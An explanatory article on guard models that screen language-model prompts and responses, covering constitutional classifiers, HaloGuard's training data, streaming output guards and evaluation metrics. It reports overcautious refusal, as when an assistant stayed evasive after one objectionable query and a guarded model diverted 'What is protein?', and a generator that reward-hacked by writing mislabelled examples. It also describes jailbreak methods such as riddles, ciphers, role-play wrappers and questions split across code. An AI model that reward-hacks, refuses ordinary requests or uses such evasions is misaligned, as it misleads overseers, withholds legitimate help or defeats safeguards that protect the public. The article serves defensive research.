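# Guard models trained from written policies, and how far they can replace aligning the model itself

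## What is a guard model, and how does it differ from aligning the model itself?

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that checks the text going into a language model, the text coming out of it, or both, and labels it allowed or forbidden. The language model it protects, which users talk to, is called the main model. A guard enforces a policy, which is a set of written rules about which content to forbid and which to permit. Companies use guards mostly against misuse, such as requests for help with a nerve agent or with breaking into a hospital's network. They also train the main model to refuse such requests. The two methods can look identical to the user because both end in a refusal, but training changes the main model itself while a guard only checks its text, and the methods fail in different ways.

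### How a main model comes to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which they feed the model billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting pretrained checkpoint can continue almost any text and has learned a good deal of chemistry, biology and programming, but developers have not yet trained it to be helpful or harmless. Given a dangerous question, it may answer it or continue the text with similar questions.

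Alignment training comes next and changes how the model behaves. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the main model to give responses that the preference model scores highly. The method typically takes tens of thousands of human labels (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*).

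If people reward a model only for helpfulness, the result is a helpful-only model, which attempts any request, including harmful ones. Rewarding harmlessness as well teaches the model to refuse, sometimes too readily. For example, Bai and colleagues had earlier trained an assistant on the judgements of crowdworkers who rated evasive answers highly. It often refused questions that were merely controversial, and after one objectionable query it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

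Such refusals are stored in the main model's weights, the adjustable numbers that also hold everything else it can do. To change which chemistry questions the model refuses, a developer has to train it again and then check that its other abilities still work.

Some people can also get around the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak might bury the request in a very long text or just use odd capitalisation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that a version of Claude without guards blocked only 14% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts. In the research paper behind that post, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that the most worrying jailbreaks are universal ones, where a single strategy works for most forbidden questions in a domain. Making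 a weapon takes many detailed answers, and a novice cannot check whether any of them is right.

### The path of one request

A guard model sits outside the main model, between it and the user. Anthropic gives the example of a policy that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

An input guard first reads the prompt alone and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The question about the condiment scores close to zero and goes through. The question about the gas scores high and is blocked before it reaches the main model. A user may disguise the question well enough to pass the input guard, but the main model may still refuse because of its alignment training. If it starts to answer, an output guard reads the response as it is generated. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the output guard updates its score at every token (a word or a piece of one) and cuts the response off once the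 score passes a set limit. A forbidden answer reaches the user only if the input guard, the main model and the output guard all fail on the same request.

A system that checked only prompts would miss harmful answers to harmless questions. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from the zoo. Checking only responses fails when the harm is hidden without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who got a main model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that its output looked innocent on its own. The paper's remedy is an exchange guard, which reads the response together with its prompt.

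### Changing the guard and leaving the model alone

Because the guard is a separate program, a developer can update, tune or remove it without changing the main model. Anthropic demonstrated this on a large scale in June 2026, when it released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when a Fable 5 user makes a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete it.

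Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access, trained a new guard against the reported technique, and restored Fable 5 on July 1. The new guard blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August the company loosened a different guard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote that guard's constitution, a policy that lists harmful and harmless categories and is used to generate training data. After they retrained the guard, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

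All this work on the guards did not change the main model's own dispositions. Anthropic said in its launch post that it expected Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to have similar levels of alignment because they are the same model underneath. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers put in place, whereas keeping control of a model depends on, among other things, how carefully they train it. Both kinds of work now affect release dates. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

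Being easy to remove is also a weakness, because anyone who can download the main model's weights can run it without the guard. This is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats downloadable models as a separate problem.

One type of guard, the probe, is harder to separate from the main model than the others. It is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe as the first stage of a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. The probe does not alter the main model, but it works only with that model, so a developer who replaces the main model needs a new probe too.

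### How to measure a guard

A guard model is a trained classifier that approximates a function. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) writes this function as f_p(x), which equals 1 if the content x is harmful under the policy p and 0 otherwise. The guard gives the content a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold the developer chooses.

At a given threshold, a guard's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the guard's flags can be mistakes even when both numbers look excellent.

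Suppose a guard with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate screens a million exchanges, 100 of which are harmful. It catches 95 of the harmful exchanges, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its roughly 1,095 flags are correct.

These inputs are realistic. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sampled user prompts at OpenAI and found self-harm in 0.04% of them (400 per million) and hateful threats in 0.017% (170 per million). For the false-positive rate, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their guards to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

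The share of flags that are right is called precision, and researchers often fold it together with recall into a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. It is more informative than plain accuracy, which is nearly useless for rare events. The guard in the example makes about 1,005 mistakes in a million, so it is 99.9% accurate. A guard that never flagged anything would make only 100 mistakes and be 99.99% accurate. Markov and colleagues ran into this problem when they audited their human labellers, whose agreement with the auditors could look arbitrarily high because nearly everything was harmless. They switched to F1, computed on samples they had picked to contain likely violations.

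But F1 depends heavily on how much of the test set is harmful. On the million exchanges above, the example guard's F1 is 0.16. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, the same guard would catch 950, wrongly flag one, and score 0.97. Many benchmarks are closer to the second mix, so a developer can't tell from a high published F1 how many users a guard will wrongly flag.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the worked example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same guard on the same million exchanges.

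| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 20 | about 100 | 44% | 0.57 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 5 | about 1,000 | 9% | 0.16 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 1 | about 10,000 | 1% | 0.02 |

The high threshold has a much higher F1 score. A company worried about biological weapons might still choose the low one, because F1 doesn't account for the possibility that a missed request could matter far more than thousands of irritated users. Anthropic made roughly that choice with Fable 5. It set the guards to fire on many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin. The margin was wide enough that when a journalist typed "What is protein?" in launch week, the system switched to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s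 Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Changing the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a better classifier, which was the aim of the August retraining.

Attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that get a forbidden answer. It is measured on the whole system, meaning the main model and its guards together. In the test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, Anthropic reported a rate of 86% for Claude alone and 4.4% for Claude with guards. This rate cannot be calculated from a guard's recall on ordinary traffic, because attackers look for the prompts that the guard misses.

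### Where the method came from

Guard models developed from the classifiers that websites use to moderate posts. The OpenAI system that Markov and colleagues described in August 2022 was a small language model with eight outputs, one for each category of unwanted content, such as violence or self-harm. Real examples of the rarer categories were hard to find, so the team had GPT-3, an early large language model, write some. Early versions of the system rated the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful. To correct this bias, the team generated more synthetic text from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Filling the gap with a group of people made a hateful sentence, while filling it with an object, such as a black blanket, made a harmless one. Later guard builders use a similar technique called paired counterfactuals, in which a harmful example and a harmless one share topic and vocabulary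 but differ in intent.

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues published that December, belongs to the other family, alignment training. They wanted to replace human labels for harmfulness with about ten written principles. A helpful-only model answered a harmful prompt, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of responses according to the principles, and its choices replaced human ones in reinforcement learning. This training changed the main model's own behaviour and did not add a separate classifier.

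A year later Meta released Llama Guard, a moderation model for chatbots. Inan and colleagues complained that existing tools didn't distinguish between what a user asks and what an AI answers, enforced one fixed policy, and were available only as paid or remote services. Meta's own experts labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the team trained a language model with seven billion weights on three-quarters of them, keeping the rest for testing. The model's first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as the score. Llama Guard is an early policy-reading guard, meaning that it receives the policy as text each time it runs, so a developer can edit the list of forbidden categories without retraining it. Meta published the weights for anyone to use.

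Constitutional Classifiers, published by Sharma and colleagues in January 2025, combined the two lines of work. Its classifiers are guards, like Llama Guard, but their training data comes from a written constitution, an idea that Anthropic traces to its earlier work on Constitutional AI. A language model, called the generator, works through the constitution's categories and writes both harmful and harmless prompts and responses to train the guard. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model as the generator because a model with ordinary alignment training would refuse to write much of the harmful text that the guard must learn to catch.

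## How does a written policy become training data?

A guard like Anthropic's learns from labelled examples that a generator writes from a constitution. The guard isn't given the constitution when it runs, so a rule affects it only through those examples. Developers therefore need rules that a generator can turn into text and a way to make sure that the text matches the rules.

### The two halves of a constitution

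Sharma and colleagues published the constitution for one of their guards, which covers only chemical weapons. The half on harmful content is short and forbids conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical (one on the strictest list of the treaty that bans chemical weapons). It also forbids help with evading export controls and suppliers' checks.

The harmless half is much longer. It includes innocent chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking, fireworks and batteries, and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry, such as writing a film review. It also includes serious crimes, such as creating a bomb, planning a school shooting and running a Ponzi scheme. This guard should let those requests through because its policy covers only chemical weapons, and other crimes are left to the main model's alignment training or to other guards. Without these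 crimes among the harmless examples, the guard could do well in training by learning to flag anything sinister, and it would then flag far more than its policy forbids.

A few of the everyday entries use similar wording to the harmful ones. They include scaling up production in agriculture, purifying natural gas and developing release systems for a computer program, while the harmful entries mention scaling up production, purification and release systems for weapons. A guard trained on both kinds of example can't rely on those phrases alone.

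### From categories to labelled examples

The helpful-only generator first writes prompts for each category and then responses to them. The labels come from the generator's instructions. For example, if it was told to write a request to buy restricted chemicals, the pipeline marks the result as harmful without a person reading it first. This makes the data cheap to produce, but the label can be wrong when the generator doesn't follow its instructions.

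Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another language model filters out refusals. Otherwise, a response like "I can't help with that" could carry the label "harmful", and the guard might learn to block the main model's own refusals. The helpful-only model also sometimes goes off topic, and Sharma and colleagues warn that off-topic text makes the guard worse too.

The pipeline then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the main model), and wrapping the examples in known jailbreaks. It also combines these changes, so one English question can become a French paraphrase inside a role-play. Each new version keeps the original label because the changes are meant to preserve the meaning. The guards generally caught more jailbreaks as the team added more kinds of change or more data.

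Finally, the team mixes in ordinary benign prompts and responses, which it collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations. These give the guard examples of harmless text that no generator wrote to fit a category.

Sharma and colleagues also trained the input guard to flag any attempt to teach the main model a cipher or private code, whatever the hidden message might be, because a coded response could get past an output guard that never sees the prompt. This rule appears in the instructions that surround each training example, not in the constitution's categories.

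### Why the later system left out red-teaming data

For their first guards, Sharma and colleagues automated red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it for new ones. The model outlined a whole conversation before filling in the turns, which produced longer and more complicated attacks than a single request would have.

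At first the team kept every attack that made the target system produce harmful text. But many of these attacks never got an answer to the forbidden question, and guards trained on them flagged too many harmless prompts. The team then compared the target's answer to each attack with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question, and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough.

All of these examples were harmful, so the team balanced them by generating about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as "What is sarin gas?" and "Are chemical weapons banned under international law?" The attacks and the harmless questions together usually made up less than 2% of the training examples.

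The first guards performed better with this data, but the team left it out of the later chemical-weapons system. In preliminary experiments, the supposedly benign examples were too similar to the constitution's harmful categories, which made the labels noisy. Sarin, for example, is a Schedule 1 chemical. A generator asked for a harmless conversation about what it is could go on to describe how people make it, and the conversation would still be labeled harmless.

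### Why harmless examples help to catch harmful ones

To measure what the harmless half of the constitution contributes, Sharma and colleagues trained guards without the data generated from it. The training data still included many harmless examples from the fixed pool of ordinary benign text. Adding the harmless-constitution data improved robustness, the share of jailbreak attempts that the guard catches, by over 40%.

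Harmless examples make this much difference because of how developers set the threshold. They first decide how many false positives they will accept, and then look for a threshold that stays within that limit. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, allowed the false-positive rate on WildChat's multi-turn conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points above that of the unguarded system. If s(x) is the guard's score for a text x, t is the threshold and α is the permitted false-positive rate, then:

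t is the lowest threshold for which P(s(x) > t | x is harmless) ≤ α

recall = P(s(x) > t | x is harmful)

If the guard gives high scores to harmless texts, the developer has to raise t, and recall falls.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer will accept 5 false flags in 1,000 harmless queries. A guard trained on few harmless chemistry questions scores 40 of those queries, about batteries and cleaning products, between 0.6 and 0.9. To flag only five of them, the developer has to set the threshold just below 0.9. If 45 out of 100 jailbreaks also score between 0.6 and 0.9, nearly all of those 45 get through. If the developer then trains the guard on more harmless chemistry questions and the 40 queries drop below 0.3, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.6. The guard then catches all 45 jailbreaks, even though their scores haven't changed.

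The team also removed one part of the harmless constitution at a time: the innocent chemistry, the unrelated crimes or the everyday requests. Each removal made the guards worse, especially the output guard, but no single part mattered most for both guards.

Developers can repeat this process to correct the guard's mistakes. They look at which harmless topics the guard wrongly flags, add those topics to the harmless constitution, generate new examples and retrain. Sharma and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this reduced false positives. Anthropic revised its biology guard in a similar way in August 2026, on a much larger scale.

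### HaloGuard's constitution and corpus

A year after the first paper, Cunningham and colleagues still made their training data the same way. One improvement they suggested for future work was synthetic data aimed at the exact boundary the guard should learn. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an input guard built around that idea. Anyone can download HaloGuard, which comes in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights, whereas Anthropic keeps its guards' weights private.

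HaloGuard's constitution is far broader than the chemical-weapons one. It has 46 policies, of which 29 describe harms, from biological weapons to copyright infringement, and 17 describe ordinary uses such as programming and creative writing. The developers divided these into 490 categories, and those into 2,940 subcategories. Earlier open guards each had roughly 9 to 14 categories.

They divided the policies so finely for two main reasons. First, a generator given a broad instruction, such as to write violent requests, tends to repeat a few stock examples, while narrow instructions force it to produce more varied ones. Second, only a narrow topic has a clear harmless counterpart. It is hard to name one for "violence", but for choosing an accelerant for arson, fire investigation is a fairly obvious one.

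Each harmful subcategory comes with a list of words it shares with legitimate requests and a list of the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with it. It also has settings for how the user asks, how much detail they want and what format the answer should take. The subcategory on accelerants has three options for each setting, which gives the generator 27 combinations to work through.

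The finished corpus has 1,259,451 records:

| Kind of record | Records | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% | Teach the guard what to block |
| Harmless but near the boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% | Stop it from blocking legitimate requests on dangerous topics |
| Ordinary | 216,137 | 17.2% | Stop it from blocking everyday requests |

Sharma and colleagues dropped harmless examples near the boundary from their later system because, although there were few such examples, their labels were too noisy. HaloGuard's developers made such examples nearly half of their corpus. That can only work if the labels are much more reliable, so most of the work in the pipeline goes into carefully making and checking these examples.

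### Paired counterfactuals

The developers' main tool is the paired counterfactual, and they specify a harmless mirror for every harmful subcategory.

For arson, the harmful prompt might ask which accelerant would make a building burn fastest. Its harmless twin might ask how a fire investigator can tell from the burn marks that someone used an accelerant. A keyword filter would treat the two alike because both are about accelerants and burning buildings, even though only the first user wants to start a fire.

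Adding harmless twins keeps the guard from relying on keywords. If the training data has 100 prompts containing the word "accelerant" and all of them are harmful, a guard can classify every one correctly by flagging the word, so training doesn't push it to learn anything subtler. Once the developers add 100 harmless twins that also contain the word, only half of the prompts with that word are harmful, and flagging it is no better than a coin toss. The guard then has to use the remaining differences between the twins, mostly their purpose.

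Random harmless text would not have this effect, because it rarely mentions accelerants, so the keyword rule would stay almost perfect. This probably helps explain why the pool of ordinary benign text was not enough in Anthropic's experiment.

Training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts can also teach a guard new shortcuts. HaloGuard's developers write each harmless counterpart from one of nine legitimate angles, including law, history, journalism and forensics. If only harmless prompts mentioned a court case or a research project, the guard might learn to treat any prompt that mentioned one as harmless, and attackers often use such pretexts. The developers therefore add educational and research pretexts, role-play and claims of authority to both harmful and harmless prompts.

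They treat encodings the same way. Harmful and harmless prompts both appear in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, so the guard can't judge a prompt by its encoding alone. Sharma and colleagues flagged every cipher, but they had an output guard that a coded response could fool, whereas HaloGuard checks only prompts. A developer who added an output guard behind HaloGuard would have to reconsider whether to flag all encoded prompts.

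An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm because its developers had translated only the harmful prompts. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers then translated both halves of each pair, and the released version covers 46 languages. This reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The generator for *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard for AI agents, also pairs risky examples with harmless ones that look similar. It is still hard to tell how much the pairs contribute. HaloGuard's smaller version had a higher average F1 than open guards many times its size, but its developers did not train a version without the pairs, so the gain could also come from the finer categories, the cleaner data or the number of examples.

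### Catching bad examples

Two experiments at Apple show how much a guard's performance depends on checking its synthetic training data. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should at first treat all labels on generated examples as weak. They trained a small guard on a million synthetic prompts, and it reached an F1 of 0.55 on ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot prompts. When they kept only the synthetic prompts that most resembled real ones, F1 rose to 0.77. Because they measured resemblance against examples from ToxicChat itself, some of the gain may come from a closer match to the benchmark rather than better labels.

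In the other experiment, the generator was trained to write harder examples and rewarded when the guard got them wrong. It learned to earn the reward easily by writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones. These examples had the wrong labels, so a guard that classified them correctly was marked wrong. After two rounds, the guard's F1 on ToxicChat had fallen from 0.57 to 0.47.

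HaloGuard's pipeline has six quality gates against such problems. It checks that each label fits the content, and it rejects or rewrites harmless examples that have drifted into usable instructions. It removes refusals and drops empty or malformed prompts. A language model then compares records with the constitution and rewrites those that don't fit. Finally, the pipeline logs what it rejected or changed so the developers can see which policies keep producing bad examples.

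The checks can fail. A filter that looked for English refusal phrases missed a refusal in Swahili, which ended up in the data as a harmless prompt. The developers replaced it with a filter that compares meanings across languages. They also had a language model check whether translated harmful prompts were still harmful. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations, although manual review found them accurate. The developers therefore switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

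A developer normally trains a guard on one part of the data and tests it on another. HaloGuard's pipeline keeps each prompt in the same part as its twin, its translations and its disguised versions. If the pipeline assigned records at random, the arson prompt could land in the training set and its French translation in the test set, and the guard would get credit for recognising something it had already seen.

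### What the policy shows and what the generator decides

A written policy lets people who don't know machine learning examine part of a guard's intended behaviour. A chemist can read Anthropic's constitution and object that it omits a legitimate kind of work. HaloGuard's records are also labelled with their policy and subcategory, so if the guard keeps flagging questions about fire investigation, its developers can find the examples that cause this and generate better ones.

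In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) argue that policies in free-form prose are too ambiguous to enforce or test reliably, and propose a standard format instead. Under each risk, the policy writer lists what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. The format is simple enough for lawyers to use and includes a version number. At IBM, where the team works, version numbers have helped staff track which definitions they used for which dataset.

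But a tidy format still leaves much to interpretation. Anthropic's harmless constitution permits "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons but doesn't specify how much detail is too much, so the generator sets that limit each time it writes an example. The generator's training can also affect the data. HaloGuard's policies apply equally in every language, but the models that translated its harmful prompts typically refused 5% to 20% of them, depending on the language, so some languages ended up with fewer harmful examples.

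In one example from *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), the pipeline had to interpret a customer-service rule to generate examples for it. The rule requires a chatbot to reply with a set message if a user repeats or rephrases the same message three times, but it does not specify whether asking the opposite question counts as rephrasing. The generator did not count it as rephrasing, and wrote a conversation in which a user asks whether adding bets to a combined wager raises the payout, then whether adding them lowers it, and then whether removing them lowers it.

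Two language models acting as judges disagreed about whether a generated example counted as one question or three. After another round of debate, they had swapped sides and still disagreed. The pipeline then sent their objections back to the generator, which replaced one of the three questions with an unrelated one about cashing out early. That avoided the dispute, but it removed the hard case from the training data without anyone deciding what the rule meant.

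## How is a guard trained to judge a response that is still being written?

The labels that a constitution produces apply to whole texts, so the pipeline records that a response is harmful but not which sentence made it so. An output guard has to decide before the response is finished, because chatbots show their answers as they generate them. If the guard waits for the last word, the developer has to either hold the whole response back or let the user read it unchecked, but deciding earlier gives the guard less text to judge. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example of a response that begins with what one would first need to synthesise a compound, and could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure.

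### A word or a number

A language model can classify text by giving its verdict as the next word, as Llama Guard does, or by outputting a number at every token.

Sharma and colleagues used the first form for their input guard. They put each conversation inside long instructions that define harmful content and give a fixed sentence for the verdict, then supplied the start of that sentence, "The dialog was". The guard only has to predict whether the next word is "harmful" or "not", and the probability it assigns to "harmful" can serve as the score.

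Their output guard uses the second form. It has a value head, a small set of new weights on top of the language model's last layer. After each token t, the value head turns the model's internal state h_t into a single number z_t, and a sigmoid function squeezes that number into a score between 0 and 1:

z_t = w · h_t + b

σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

A language model reads from left to right, so h_t depends only on the tokens up to t. One pass over a response therefore gives a score for every point at which the guard might stop it. The guard keeps its earlier calculations, so it processes only the new token when one arrives.

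A next-word guard has to answer its question again each time it checks a partial response. Alibaba's Qwen team simulated this in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by resubmitting the whole response so far after every 32 new tokens. For a 320-token response, the guard must process 1,760 tokens over ten submissions, while a guard with a value head processes 320.

Sharma and colleagues trained their input and output guards in both forms, and the next-word form was still more accurate for both, though by less for the output guard. They suggest that predicting a word is closer to what the model did in pretraining, and that the value head's new weights may overfit when training data is limited. A next-word guard also gets a description of its task in its instructions. They kept the value head for the output guard anyway because it made streaming simpler to implement.

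### Scores that the guard cannot take back

To train the output guard, Sharma and colleagues minimise this loss:

L = λ · L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_t is the guard's prediction of y after token t. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, measures how far the prediction is from the label. It equals −ln(p_t) for a harmful response and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, and the loss sums it over every token. L_next is the pretraining loss for predicting the next token. It is meant to keep the model from losing its general grasp of language while it learns to classify, and λ sets its weight.

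The obvious choice for p_t is the score at token t. But what matters to the user is the highest score so far, because the response stops for good once any score passes the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a guard gives these invented scores to a response of five tokens:

| Prediction used in the loss | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Total BCE if harmless | Total BCE if harmful |
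|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at each token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| Running maximum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The guard stops this response at the third token, whatever the later scores are. If the response is harmless, the user loses the rest of it because of a single spike. The per-token loss treats the spike as one bad score among four good ones, whereas the running maximum carries it forward to the later tokens and more than doubles the penalty. If the response is harmful, the guard has correctly stopped it by the third token and the low scores after that do no damage, though the per-token loss, unlike the running maximum, still penalises them.

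The running maximum has a drawback, though. In the example, the last three terms all depend on the third score, so training gets no signal from the fourth and fifth tokens. This can make training unstable, especially early on. Sharma and colleagues therefore move gradually from one to the other:

p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max_{s ≤ t} σ(z_s)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. When ω is 0.5, the prediction for the fifth token is 0.45, halfway between that token's own score and the running maximum.

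A guard can correctly flag a response and still stop it too late. To measure how often this happened, the team took 10,000 full responses to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. Where the output guard did the blocking, they cut the response at the first token that passed the threshold. A language model then compared each shortened response with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question. It judged 117 of the shortened responses harmful, so 1.17% of the attempts leaked harmful text before the stop.

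The software around the guard also has to act on the score immediately. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. As a result, one attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, even though the guard had flagged the responses.

### The starting checkpoint

A guard starts as an existing language model, and a developer may have several versions to choose from. Sharma and colleagues compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using the same data and training settings: the pretrained checkpoint, a version with alignment training, and a version with further training to be helpful only. The pretrained checkpoint produced the best input and output guards.

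They think alignment training leaves the model with an idea of harm that conflicts with the constitution's. For example, an aligned model may have learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the chemical-weapons constitution lists making an ordinary bomb among its harmless categories. The guard would have to unlearn the first rule before it could learn the second. This explanation fits the helpful-only model less well, because its extra training pushed it towards answering everything. They suggest that this training also left a bias, but they did not test the explanation for either model.

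Not all developers have followed this advice. The Qwen team trained the next-word version of its guard from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

### Reading the response with its prompt

Sharma and colleagues' output guard does not take the prompt as input. If the same response is harmless after one prompt and harmful after another, the guard gives it the same score both times, so any threshold misclassifies one of the two cases.

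Attackers can create such cases on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The clues identify the ingredients as hydrogen and salt, and the product as hydrochloric acid. The main model answers in the riddle's terms, with advice on collecting sun's fire in a glass vessel. On its own, the answer reads like a fairy tale, but anyone who has seen the clues can recognize it as chemistry.

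An exchange guard first reads the prompt alone, as an input guard does, and can block it. If the prompt passes, the guard reads the response in batches of tokens as the main model generates it, each time together with the prompt.

This also helps against attacks that break a forbidden question into pieces. In one example, the pieces are the outputs of small functions scattered through a program, and the prompt tells the main model to join them and reply with a pair of brackets after every letter. The prompt looks like code, but once the main model starts to reassemble the question, the text resembles the ciphers that Anthropic's input guards learn to flag.

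Cunningham and colleagues used their standard input guard as the exchange guard, without needing a new training method. That may have worked because the earlier input guard's instructions already covered both sides of a conversation, including unfinished responses. Attackers found serious weaknesses in the exchange guard about half as often per attempt as in the older pair of guards.

### Finding the token where harm begins

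Both the per-token loss and the running maximum compare every prediction with the label of the complete response. This causes trouble when the same innocent opening appears in both harmful and harmless responses. If it appears equally often in each, and the guard gives it a probability p of being harmful, the average loss on that opening is −½ ln(p) − ½ ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the guard to rate an innocent opening as 50% likely to be harmful.

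Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by changing how much each token counts. They multiply the loss at token t by a weight:

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z_s/τ)

Tokens with high scores before the sigmoid (z) get nearly all the weight. With τ set to 1, a token with z = 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with z = −2. Scoring an innocent opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the response later turns harmful, but a confident false alarm in a harmless response still adds a lot. Probes trained with this loss, using scores averaged over 16 tokens to smooth out spikes, let fewer jailbreaks through than probes trained with the running maximum, whether that maximum was introduced at once or gradually.

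The other solution is to label individual tokens. People find this slow and often disagree about where harm starts, so the Qwen team automated it for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard with one value head for the prompt and another for the response. For each harmful response in the training data, the pipeline works as follows:

1. It cuts the response off after each token and has several language models continue it from there.
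2. The next-word version of the guard judges the completed responses. If at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot.
3. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reads only the text up to the candidate token and judges whether it is already unsafe.
4. The first token that passes both tests marks the start of the harm. That token and all later ones get the harmful label, and the earlier ones count as safe.

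The third step exists because some models continue almost any text on a dangerous topic in a harmful way. Without it, the pipeline could label an innocent word as harmful because of what these models usually write after it.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, argue that a guard should predict what usually follows rather than look for a boundary. To train their guard, StreamGuard, they sample 16 continuations from four models for each unfinished response, score how harmful each result is, and use the average as the target. An opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a guard like Qwen's may let it pass, while StreamGuard should give it a high score. This approach can stop a response before any harm appears, but it can also cut off one that was about to turn into a refusal. The target also depends on which models write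 the continuations.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only after it labels two tokens in a row as harmful, so a single odd score doesn't stop the response. Its F1 score was about two points lower on average than that of the version that reads complete responses. To test its timing, the Qwen team had people mark the first harmful sentence in 813 harmful responses. The guard's first flag fell in the marked sentence nearly 86% of the time.

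That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a guard that flagged everything immediately would also score well. Kavumba and colleagues found that the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of these responses. Their own comparison on the same data has a similar weakness. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of the responses in time, against 89.9% for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream, but any flag before the end of the marked sentence counted as in time. All 813 responses were harmful, so the test could not penalise a guard for stopping harmless ones.

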